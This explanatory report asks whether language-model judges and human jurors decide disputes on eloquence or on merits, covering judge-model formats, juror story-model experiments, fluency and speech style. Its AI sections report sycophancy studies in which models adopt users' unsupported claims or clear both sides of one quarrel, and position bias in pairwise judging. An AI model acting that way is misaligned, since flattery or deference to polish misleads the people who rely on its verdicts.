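# Do language models judge disputes by eloquence or by merits?

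## What merits and eloquence mean, and how a model comes to judge a dispute

Adjudication is the settling of a dispute by an outsider, such as a juror, arbitrator or examiner, who hears each side and gives a verdict. Psychologists and lawyers have long asked how much such verdicts depend on the strength of a case and how much on how well it is presented. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text. Developers use them to grade other models' answers, members of the public ask them who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and legal researchers test them as decision-makers. Some AI safety researchers also want them to judge debates in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model decides between them. A model used in any of these ways is called a judge model.

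### One deposit, two letters

Suppose that a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps most of the deposit. The tenant writes to an arbitrator:

> He kept $900 of the $1,200. It was for the stain on the carpet and for nail holes, from some pictures I'd put up. The stain is on the list of existing damage, which we both signed when I moved in. I was there two years.

With a better ear, the same tenant might have written this:

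> When I moved in, my landlord and I both signed a list of existing damage, which includes a carpet stain. Two years later he kept $900 of my $1,200 deposit for that stain and for the nail holes where I had hung pictures.

Both letters give the arbitrator the same list, the same holes and the same sum. If the second letter recovers more money than the first, the difference is not due to the facts.

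The merits of a dispute are the facts, evidence and rules that ought to decide it. Here they include the signed list and the local law on ordinary wear. Eloquence is anything in the telling that adds no fact, evidence or reason, such as wording, order, confidence and polish. Courts draw a similar line. In the western United States, federal judges can read jurors the Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, under which only testimony and exhibits count. What the lawyers say "is intended to help you interpret the evidence, but it is not evidence". The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions* also warn jurors against being influenced by sympathy and personal likes or dislikes.

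Eloquence has three layers. The shallowest is wording. "That same stain" is sharper than "the stain", and a fluent sentence is easier to take in than a clumsy one. The next is story structure. The better letter tells events in order, so the reader already knows about the list when the landlord makes his charge, and the charge looks unfair. The deepest is the choice and order of arguments. The tenant can stress the signed list and pass quickly over the nail holes, or open with the holes and sound like someone making excuses.

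This last layer is partly a matter of merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways in which one advocate can outdo another. An advocate may find a point that the other missed, which gives the judge a new consideration and plausibly improves the decision. Or an advocate may make the same point more convincingly, through style or structure, which makes the judge more likely to agree without learning anything. By this distinction, choosing which arguments to press counts as eloquence only if the judge already has the other arguments in the file.

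### Why the line is hard to draw

If the tenant had written "I think the stain is on the list" because they were unsure, an editor who cut "I think" as padding would change the evidence. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer depends on how strong the evidence is. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rejected the claim that there is strong evidence for the health benefits of moderate drinking when the claim stood alone, because the evidence is mixed, but endorsed it when a speaker in a conversation made the same claim. A judge that dismissed every hedge as style would miss the difference between the accurate answer and the confident one. But many people also say "I think" out of politeness, and the two uses look the same in writing.

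The order of an argument raises a different problem. The landlord in the example kept one lump sum for two items and never said how much went to each. Neither letter mentions this, but the better one puts the sum right beside the two items, and a busy arbitrator might only then think to ask for a breakdown. The rearrangement helps a real reader notice a reason that a perfectly attentive reader would have seen anyway. Whether an arrangement counts as eloquence therefore depends partly on who is reading, and no definition fully avoids this. A verdict that changes when an argument is reordered may have improved, whereas a change caused by swapping in synonyms almost certainly means that one of the two verdicts is mistaken.

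### Open to argument, but not unduly

Suttle and Lillis want a judge who is "persuadable, but not unduly so". A judge whom nobody could persuade would be immune to eloquence, but natural justice gives each party the right to be heard (*audi alteram partem*), and a hearing means little before someone who has already decided. The maxim also has an older, more practical rationale, which is that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. But judges also have a duty to reach a view of their own, and a judge who sides with whoever spoke last or best has let the advocates decide.

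Persuadability is how far a verdict depends on who argues a side or how they argue it. Suttle and Lillis, who had stronger and weaker advocates argue against each other before a range of judge models, decline to specify a correct level. They call the acceptable level a political question because it depends on how a justice system should treat people who argue badly. Low persuadability also doesn't prove that a judge is good. Its verdicts may be stable because it assesses the case independently, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and picks a side on irrelevant grounds.

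Language models seem to have trouble resisting unsupported claims while staying open to well-supported ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on factual questions, each with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Sometimes the suggestion came from the user with no support, and sometimes from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. In half the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. A good judge would respond much more to good support than to bare assertion, and neither model showed a wide gap between the two. Instructing models to resist the user also made them less likely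 to adopt suggestions from trustworthy sources, and among the leading models the two drops were closely correlated (0.87).

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge, though some researchers have trained specialised judges. The prompt is the text that a person or program sends the model. It contains an instruction, the material to judge, often a list of criteria, and the format for the reply. A program then extracts the result from the model's reply.

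In the pairwise format, the model compares two texts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function that takes an instruction *i* and two responses, *r*ₘ and *r*ₙ, and returns either *m* or *n*. Some versions allow degrees of preference. For example, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) offered five replies in *The Format is the Filter*, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

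In the scoring format, the model sees one text at a time. Gondara and colleagues had three judge models score the same 15,406 responses with an accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used at most 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five, which gave about the resolution of 7 to 12 evenly used grades. With accept or reject, two or more responses tied for first place on over three quarters of the prompts.

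The verdict format is the closest to a court. Suttle and Lillis gave each judge model the facts of a case, a statement of the legal issue and an argument for each party. They asked it to think step by step and to write only the name of the party that should win on the last line. They discarded 35 of the 24,000 trials because the output named no clear winner. They also noticed that the name on the last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it.

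The judging format matters for eloquence because it determines what happens when two cases are close. A scoring judge can give them the same score, while a pairwise judge almost always picks one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the formats on 7,000 pairs of responses and found 3,662 pairs where the scores tied although the reference standard preferred one response. When asked to compare those pairs directly, the judge picked a side 97.9% of the time, and its picks were 78.5% accurate. So the forced choice mostly brought out knowledge that was not visible in the scores.

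When the merits are equal, though, a forced choice has to rest on something else. Gondara and colleagues showed judges the same response twice, as A and as B, so that any answer except a tie could reflect only position. DeepSeek's model called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen's 99.6%. Nvidia's Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time, and on average it favoured A by almost a full grade. This is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever side comes first or whichever comes last. Polished writing could decide a close case in the same way.

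A human arbitrator can visit the flat and look at the carpet, but a judge model in these set-ups has only the prompt and what it retains from training, such as general knowledge of tenancy law. It learns everything specific to the dispute from text that someone wrote, and the same words carry both the merits and the eloquence.

### How training could pass on a taste for polish

Developers train many models partly on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose one. The developers then fit a reward function *r*, which gives every response a number, so that the probability of an annotator preferring *y* to *y*′ is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Finally, they train the language model to write high-reward responses without straying too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia,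 2026) shows that when this training pressure is weak, the frequency of any given feature of the responses changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured over the responses the model would have written anyway. The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but the result also applies to polish. If annotators rate polished answers more highly than their content deserves, training makes the model's writing more polished. Some evidence suggests that annotators do this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which annotators favoured more conventional text over equally correct alternatives. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judging sentence by sentence agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI's notes on a text, but 43.9% preferred the AI's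 notes overall and 23.4% the human's. The study attributes this gap to style and structure. These findings concern what models write. A model trained to write polished text may plausibly also favour it when judging disputes, but that needs separate evidence.

A better-known side effect of preference training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic only when the user signals a belief or a wish, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or candour. Warmth is not sycophancy by this definition, and neither is a change of mind on better evidence.

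Sycophancy and susceptibility to eloquence are different faults, since one depends on who is asking and the other on how well somebody writes. They can act together, as when a tenant pastes the polished letter into a chatbot, asks "Was I cheated?" and benefits from both. Two findings suggest that sycophancy may still matter when a neutral official submits both sides' letters and the judge model has no user to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that only a private grader would see their answers, and the user's false belief swayed them about as much as before. Rabbani and colleagues had models judge conversations between other people, and three of the four, all older models, endorsed a claim more readily when a speaker made it than when it stood alone. Part of what looks like flattery may be a tendency to give bare assertions too much weight, which would also affect a model acting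 as a judge.

### Three kinds of dispute, and what counts as an error

The quarrel over the deposit contains three different disputes. One is whether the stain is on the signed list. This is a factual question with a known answer, because anyone can look at the list, and a verdict that contradicts the list is wrong. Exam marking is the same kind of dispute, except that it allows partial credit. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, so it can err about a missing step as well as about the result. A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad hold that one should assess a change of mind by the support available at the time, whatever the truth turns out to be. By that standard, an arbitrator who believes the tenant because the tenant writes well has judged badly, even if the tenant is right.

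A hard case is a dispute on which competent experts disagree. Whether a few nail holes after two years are damage or ordinary wear may be one. To find such cases, Suttle and Lillis used appeal court decisions in which at least one judge had dissented. No single verdict in a hard case can be counted as an error, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Error shows only across repeated trials, when the verdict changes but only the phrasing or the order of the parties is different. If the advocates' arguments also differ in substance, a changed verdict may be proper.

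A dispute can also be a conflict between people, such as whether the landlord treated the tenant shabbily. Researchers often take such conflicts from Reddit's forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether they were at fault. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, used the top comment as a stand-in for the right answer, though a weak one. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, caution that these verdicts come from one online community and are not objective moral truth.

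A more robust test checks whether the model's verdicts are consistent. In one of Klem and Peters's examples, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. A second version describes the same evening from the mother's side, and the model finds each narrator not at fault. Klem and Peters call this moral sycophancy. People can quarrel without either being at fault, so clearing both is a contradiction only if at least one was to blame. The test therefore uses quarrels in which the forum had blamed one side, which means it still depends a little on the forum's judgment.

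## How coherent stories win belief from human jurors

Jurors did not see the disputed events, so they have to choose between other people's accounts. In *Storytelling in criminal trials* (1978), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued that they do this much as people judge everyday anecdotes. The law gives jurors little guidance on how to combine evidence, so they fall back on storytelling to organise it. Bennett developed the idea with Martha Feldman in *Reconstructing Reality in the Courtroom* (1981), drawing on some sixty criminal cases, from petty offences to murder.

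### True stories and invented ones

Bennett and Feldman also ran an experiment in which students told stories to other students. Some of the stories were true and others were made up, and the listeners had to guess which were which. Their guesses were no better than chance, but they depended on how the story was structured. Bennett and Feldman looked for structural ambiguities, places where a listener cannot tell how an action connects with the setting, the people or their purposes. The tenant's letter in the deposit dispute would have a structural ambiguity if it mentioned a signed list but never explained who had signed it or why. The more ambiguities a story had, the less likely listeners were to believe it, whether or not it was true.

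The experiment differed from a trial in that the students had nothing at stake and heard one anecdote at a time, with no opposing side and no exhibits. The criteria also require a lot of judgment from the scorer, and people who apply them to real testimony often disagree. Most importantly, Bennett and Feldman measured the structure of the stories but did not control it. Students who told well-structured stories may also have sounded more confident, and the listeners may have responded to that confidence.

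### From evidence to verdict

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie turned the idea into the story model, a theory of how a juror gets from testimony to a verdict. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) describes trial evidence as hard to use in the form jurors hear it. Witnesses present the events out of order, nobody saw some of the crucial moments, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. The model has three steps.

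The juror first builds a story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and a general expectation of what a story contains. In a typical story, something sets events off, people form goals and act on them, and consequences follow. If a piece is missing, the juror notices and may infer it. A juror can build several stories from the same evidence but usually accepts the one that seems most coherent. Pennington and Hastie define coherence as a combination of completeness, consistency (the story doesn't contradict itself) and plausibility (it resembles things that happen in the world). This report uses "narrative coherence" in the same sense.

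The juror also has to learn the possible verdicts, usually from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Each verdict requires particular facts about who did what, in what circumstances and in what state of mind. Jurors hear these abstract definitions once and often misunderstand them. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe mock jurors who struggled with the rule that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many thought it meant that the defendant should never have been at the scene, which would rule out almost any claim of self-defence.

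Finally, the juror matches the accepted story to a verdict. If the story has the defendant "pinned against a wall", for instance, the juror must decide whether that counts as "unable to escape". If some requirement of a guilty verdict remains in reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit. The juror's confidence depends on how coherent the story is, how well it fits the verdict, and whether a rival story is about as good.

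The model competes with the view that jurors weigh each item of evidence and add up the results. The two views differ most clearly when one item fits two stories. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) examines the 2008 Wisconsin trial of Mark Jensen for poisoning his wife Julie. Shortly before her death, she had given a neighbour a letter naming her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution argued that she was frightened and had foreseen her murder, while the defence argued that she was depressed and had planned her suicide to frame her unfaithful husband. The letter is arguably consistent with both stories, so a juror can't give it a weight without first choosing one. The jurors interpreted it as the prosecution did, called it the most important evidence and convicted. Griffin worries that they may have accepted the more plausible story in place of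 proof beyond reasonable doubt. That story may still have been true, since a second jury convicted Jensen in 2023 without seeing the letter.

Pennington and Hastie first tested the model in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986) by interviewing people drawn from jury pools, each of whom decided a case individually. People who reached different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts. The disagreement therefore seemed to arise at the first step, when people built their stories.

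A later study used a surprise memory test. OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) summarises the materials, which came from the real trial of a man called Johnson for killing a man called Caldwell after a confrontation outside a bar. Participants read 119 statements of evidence and gave a verdict. Those who convicted remembered more of the statements from the prosecution's story, and also falsely remembered reading more statements that the story implied. Those who acquitted did the same with the defence's story. This suggests that people build stories without an interviewer prompting them, but they could have picked a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. To rule that out, Pennington and Hastie had to change the story and see whether the verdict changed with it.

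### The same evidence in a different order

For this experiment, Pennington and Hastie recorded a summary of the Johnson trial in 100 sentences, 50 for each side. They played it to 130 college students, followed by a judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence. All the students heard the same sentences, with the prosecution's half first. Within each half, the sentences came either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, following the testimony at the original trial. This gave four combinations, with these conviction rates:

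| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The same hundred sentences produced a conviction rate of 78% when only the prosecution's were in story order, and 31% when only the defence's were. On average, story order for the prosecution raised the conviction rate by about 21 percentage points, and story order for the defence lowered it by about 25. When both sides used the same order, the rate was close to 60% whether or not that was story order, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the students were spread evenly, each condition had only about 32 of them, which leaves each percentage uncertain by some 15 points in either direction. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between 31% and 78%.

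This is strong evidence that the ease of building a story affects the verdict, since the experimenters chose the order and it had no bearing on Johnson's guilt. But eloquence may not explain the whole effect, because a clear order may help people notice real connections between pieces of evidence, as the better-arranged letter did in the deposit dispute. In a set of experiments from 1992, Pennington and Hastie found that memory for the evidence was equally good in all conditions, and they concluded that the story structure itself was affecting decisions. This counts against the simpler objection that people forget badly ordered evidence, but a juror can remember two facts and still fail to connect them.

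Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than those who heard one side or neither in story order. This fits the model badly, because a good rival story should have made them less sure. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge that they had not predicted this result. Perhaps clear material makes people feel they have understood the case, and they take that feeling as a sign that they have judged it correctly.

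Presenting one side's evidence first seems to matter less than giving it a narrative order. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) describes a mock trial in which some participants saw the evidence for guilt before the rest. They leaned strongly towards conviction halfway through, but the effect did not last once they had seen everything. In the 1992 experiments, people who gave a single judgment at the end followed the story model, while people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence started from a first impression and adjusted it step by step. Asking for judgments along the way may therefore make the overall story less important, but it may also give more weight to jurors' first impressions.

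Strict chronology isn't always best, either. In *Narrative Plausibility*, Canter, Grieve and colleagues (2003) asked people in Liverpool city centre to rate short statements by suspects on ten scales, such as true, convincing and honest, for a total score between 10 and 100. A burglary suspect's statement scored 70 in its normal order and 66 with the parts rearranged. When the suspect also mentioned having been in trouble for burglary before, it scored 68 in the normal order and 47 rearranged. But a statement about a fatal fight scored higher when rearranged, 73 against 66. Canter and colleagues noticed that the rearranged version opened with the death, which gave the reader a summary of the story. They rewrote the statement, shuffled it differently and tested it on 60 more people, and this time the normal order scored higher, 72 against 62. They made this change after an unwelcome result,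 which calls for a little caution, but their explanation is reasonable. Newspaper reports also begin with the outcome, and readers follow them easily. Readers may find a statement more believable when they can tell early on what sort of story it is.

Hastie and Pennington think jurors pay too much attention to whether a story is consistent and plausible, and too little to whether the witnesses are credible and the inferences strong. They also watched four trial judges work through two of the mock cases. The judges built stories too, but they looked early for the facts the legal definitions required and spent much more time on credibility. Four judges are too few to establish a difference, but the observation suggests legal training may help somewhat.

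Jurors still consider the evidence. The review *Jury Decision Making* concludes that juries generally weigh evidence and apply the law well, and Griffin argues that jurors combine stories with more analytic reasoning. Reordering may also have had so much influence in the Johnson case because the evidence was fairly balanced. With both sides in witness order, 63% of students convicted. Reordering would help a defendant less if the evidence of guilt were overwhelming. Hastie and Pennington add that they had mostly studied ordinary criminal cases, leaving out those that arouse strong prejudice or emotion.

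### How listeners treat coherent tellers

Coherence also affects what people think of the storyteller. Vanaken, Bijttebier and Hermans (2020), in *I like you better when you are coherent*, played four recordings to 96 people, mostly young women studying at a Belgian university. In each recording, a speaker described a personal memory for about a minute and a half. Two of the four accounts were coherent. Listeners trusted the coherent speakers more, felt more empathy for them, and were more willing to spend time with them and help them in practical ways.

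The four recordings were about different things, however. The coherent speakers talked about graduating from school or a friend's suicide, and the incoherent ones about falling in love or their parents' divorce. Listeners may feel more for someone who has lost a friend than for someone whose parents have divorced. Vanaken and Hermans (2020), in *Be coherent and become heard*, controlled for topic by writing eight versions of each of 16 stories, which varied in coherence. With 107 listeners from a similar population, coherent speakers again did better, but only when the memory was happy. Witnesses in court mostly describe unhappy events, so the findings may not apply to them.

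These experiments also define coherence more broadly than story order. Their scale gives up to three points each for context (a specific time and place), chronology, and theme, which covers the speaker's feelings about the event and whether they have come to terms with it. An investigator could check a date and a place, so listeners were partly rewarding content. In the second experiment, however, chronology and theme mattered most, and neither depends much on such facts.

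Both studies measured listeners' attitudes to the speaker, but only the first measured trust, and neither asked listeners to decide a dispute. A juror may like a witness and still disbelieve them. The results do suggest that a coherent account could help a witness by earning jurors' trust, as well as by making the case easier to follow, because jurors who trust a witness have less reason to check the story. How fluently a witness speaks is a separate influence from how coherent the story is.

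### Is coherence evidence of truth?

Favouring the more coherent story would be sensible if true stories tended to be more coherent. How much a juror should favour it depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(coherent | true) / P(coherent | false)

By Bayes' rule, a juror who finds an account coherent should multiply their prior odds that it is true by the ratio of the probability that a true account is coherent to the probability that a false one is. Suppose that 70% of true accounts and 60% of false ones are coherent. The ratio is then about 1.17, and a juror who started at even odds should move only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), a probability of about 0.54. For the juror to reach 0.8, a true account would have to be four times as likely as a false one to be coherent.

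These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones must vary with the kind of dispute and how much help the tellers get. If lawyers can make nearly any account coherent, both probabilities approach 1 and so does their ratio, so coherence no longer helps the juror judge who is honest. If liars rehearse more than honest people, the ratio can fall below 1 and coherence becomes a reason for doubt. In the Johnson experiment, the ratio for sentence order was exactly 1, because the experimenters would have used the same orders whether Johnson was guilty or not. The order should therefore have affected people's judgments only by helping them understand the evidence.

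Some components of coherence are better evidence of truth than others. Consistency is useful because an account that contradicts itself must be false somewhere. Plausibility depends partly on how often such things happen, which is legitimate evidence, although it counts against true accounts of unusual events. Completeness can mislead, because a story that gives the defendant a motive feels more complete than one that leaves it out, yet the probability that he had this motive and committed the act can never exceed the probability that he committed the act. The motive is a reason to believe the story only if there is evidence for it. If the storyteller added it to fill a gap, it makes the story less probable even though the story is more satisfying.

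Philosophers have put the question in more general terms. Other things being equal, is a more coherent set of claims more likely to be true? Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved under slightly different assumptions that no measure of coherence can guarantee this. In Bovens and Hartmann's version, several independent and equally reliable witnesses each report one claim. Let *x* be the probability that a witness makes the report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that they make it if it is true. A perfect witness has an *x* of 0 and a useless one an *x* of 1. Let *a*₀ be the probability, before anyone testifies, that all the claims are true, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ the probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false. Once three witnesses have made their reports, the probability that everything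 they said is true is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³).

Suppose two sets of three claims each start with a 10% chance of being wholly true. In set A, there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60% chance that all three are. In set B, there is a 10% chance that exactly one is false and an 80% chance that exactly two are. If good witnesses (*x* = 0.1) report the claims, the chance that all three are true rises to 77% for set A and 85% for set B, but with poor witnesses (*x* = 0.5) the order reverses, and it rises to only 31% for A and 29% for B. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to one another, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher is therefore less likely to be true than the other with either the good witnesses or the poor ones.

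Coherence still has some value under the theorem. For some pairs of sets, one ranks higher however reliable the witnesses are, and Bovens and Hartmann call that one more coherent. Olsson's work adds a condition that matters more in practice: agreement supports a claim only if the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own. A single litigant's story doesn't meet this condition. One person wrote all the parts of the tenant's letter and could have adjusted each to fit the others, so the letter's internal consistency is weak evidence, much weaker than its agreement with a list that the landlord signed two years earlier.

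Some research does find that better-told accounts are more accurate. For *Narrative skill and testimonial accuracy in typically developing children*, Brown, Brown and colleagues (2018) staged an event for 109 children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities, and later interviewed them and checked their answers against what had happened. Children whose accounts contained more of certain markers of coherence were more accurate and better at resisting misleading questions, even after the researchers allowed for mental age and disability. The best predictor among these markers was how much of the event's content the children recalled, which is close to a measure of memory. A well-organised memory may help a child both to tell the story and to get it right. The study shows that coherence can help distinguish good memories from poor ones, but because these children had no reason to lie, it doesn't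 show whether coherence can help identify dishonest witnesses.

Adults can also sincerely tell a coherent and complete story that is wrong. The philosophical paper *Stories as evidence* points out that people who don't know why they did something tend to offer a plausible reason, and that people with damaged memories fill the gaps with events that suit their values and self-image.

Statement analysis, a method psychologists use to assess whether testimony is truthful, even counts some disorder in a witness's favour. Its best-known form, criteria-based content analysis, grew out of work in Germany on children's testimony about sexual abuse. One criterion is "unstructured production", in which the witness jumps about, digresses and returns to earlier points. The idea is that people can recount a real memory in any order, but tend to tell an invented story in the sequence they prepared. Another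 criterion, logical structure, requires the scattered pieces to fit together. Statement analysis and the story model therefore both link consistency to credibility, but a tidy order makes testimony more credible in the story model and less credible in statement analysis.

The reasoning behind this criterion assumes that a false account is invented. In *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) tested the method on a harder case by having trained judges assess people's accounts of real events and of events that researchers had planted in their memories by suggestion. People believed the planted events too, so they had no prepared lie to stick to. The criterion makes most sense when a witness may be lying and tells the story freely, without help. If a lawyer puts an honest witness's rambling statement into chronological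 order before the hearing, a juror will probably find it easier to believe, but a statement analyst will have lost one of the signs that it was true.

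## How fluent speech and skilled lawyers affect human judgments

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy something, such as a sentence, is to take in, and they have tested whether people mistake it for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones true more often than that, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

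The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If one judgment were drawn at random from each condition, the easy-to-read statement would be rated as more true only about 54% of the time. Later results conflict. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe how the psychologist Christian Unkelbach replicated the finding and then reversed it by first giving people practice in which the hard-to-read statements tended to be true. People may therefore link ease with truth because experience has taught them to. But Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. They combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

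Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is larger and much better established. In a typical experiment, people read obscure claims and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated claims were rated 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for the likelihood that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. False claims gained about as much from repetition as true ones.

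The size of the effect depended on what people did when they first encountered a claim. It was 0.47 if they simply read or heard the claim, but only 0.10 if they had to judge its truth straight away. Jurors know from the start that they have to judge what they hear, so the lower figure may fit them better. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection from judging a claim straight away seems to wear off after about two days, and many trials last longer. A lawyer may therefore benefit from repeating a claim throughout a long trial, though the experiments mostly used trivia that nobody was there to dispute.

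Other kinds of fluency have been studied less. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) cites experiments in which people were more likely to believe sayings that rhymed and statements in concrete language. Favoring concrete statements may be partly sensible, since they are easier to check. Background noise is a better test of fluency alone because it has no bearing on whether a statement is true. In *The medium helps the message*, Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014) played French children two recordings that disagreed about which box held a toy, one with more noise than the other. Five-year-olds chose the clearer recording's answer 65.5% of the time and four-year-olds 58.9%, while three-year-olds showed no preference. The children could repeat both sentences, so they had understood them. They had no other evidence about where the toy was, which is rarely true of someone deciding a dispute.

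### Hesitant witnesses

In 1974, a research team recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, to find out how witnesses talk. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a style it calls "powerless" speech. Its features are hedges ("I think", "sort of"), fillers such as "uh", very polite forms, statements that end on a rising note, and overuse of words like "definitely". Poor and less educated witnesses used it most, and women used it more than men. Expert witnesses and well-educated professional men used it least. Listeners who trust powerless speech less will therefore tend to trust people of low status less.

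Researchers had actors record testimony in a "powerless" and a "powerful" style and played it to students. In one example, a witness is asked how long she waited for an ambulance. She answers "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless version and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful one. In the best-known of these experiments, *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Erickson, Lind and colleagues found that the powerful style made witnesses more credible. Conley and colleagues concluded that coaching before a trial can make a witness more believable and that instructions from the judge are unlikely to solve the problem.

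But the powerful answer is also a stronger claim, because it drops the hedges along with the "uh". A hedge can be evidence, like the tenant's "I think" in the deposit dispute. Most experiments on powerless speech mix hedges with hesitations, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to eloquence alone.

Later experiments found effects beyond impressions of the speaker. In *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), hedges and hesitations also affected how guilty listeners thought a defendant was. In *Linguistic power and persuasion* (Holtgraves and Lasky, 1999), people who heard a powerless version of a message thought its arguments were worse and agreed with it less. *Language power and persuasion* (Areni and Sparks, 2005) presented a new consumer product in print or on video, and powerful language was more persuasive in both. *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message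 Processing, and Persuasion* (Hosman and Siltanen, 2011) varied the quality of the arguments separately from the use of tag questions ("isn't it?"). Both affected what people thought of the speaker and the message, so the listeners were still attending to the arguments.

The overall size of the effect is uncertain. A 1998 meta-analysis by Nancy Burrell and Randal Koper found powerful language more persuasive, but it rested on fewer than ten effect sizes. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a 2021 review by O'Keefe and Hoeken, excluded it for that reason. The review covered 1,149 studies of 30 other choices, such as whether to tell a story or to mention opposing arguments, and found a typical correlation with persuasion of about 0.10. That is comparable to winning over 55 people in a hundred instead of 45. The choice that was more persuasive on average was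 often less persuasive in individual studies. An advocate therefore can't rely on any single device, although an advantage of that size could still decide a close case.

### When the speaker cannot help it

Some people hesitate for reasons other than doubt. Maras, Park and colleagues (*Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, 2025) showed a short film of a fight to 26 people who stammer and 41 who don't, then interviewed them about it. The two groups were about equally accurate, with 89% of details correct for the people who stammer and 87% for the others. When they described the fight in their own words, the people who stammer gave fewer correct details, 38 on average against 47, but the gap closed once the interviewer asked specific questions. Some had avoided words they expected to stammer on, and one of them felt that "the essence of the story is lost" that way. Trying to sound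 fluent may therefore have led them to leave out some of the content.

The researchers then used 30 of these witnesses in an experiment with 150 mock jurors, each of whom watched one. They expected the jurors to find witnesses who stammer less credible, but the results were mixed. The jurors rated them slightly less confident (6.3 out of 10 against 6.8) and slightly more trustworthy (7.6 against 7.3). Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Only a joint test of all four credibility ratings was significant, and it treated jurors who had watched the same witness as independent. In a further experiment with a single witness, jurors who knew that he had a stammer trusted him more than those who didn't. One juror in the earlier experiment took the hesitation for uncertainty until the researchers explained it. Listeners may hold hesitation against a witness mainly when they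 think it reveals something about the evidence.

Jurors who thought a witness spoke well also tended to find that witness credible, whether or not the witness stammered. Speech ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in credibility ratings. But each juror gave both ratings, so a good overall impression of the witness could have raised both.

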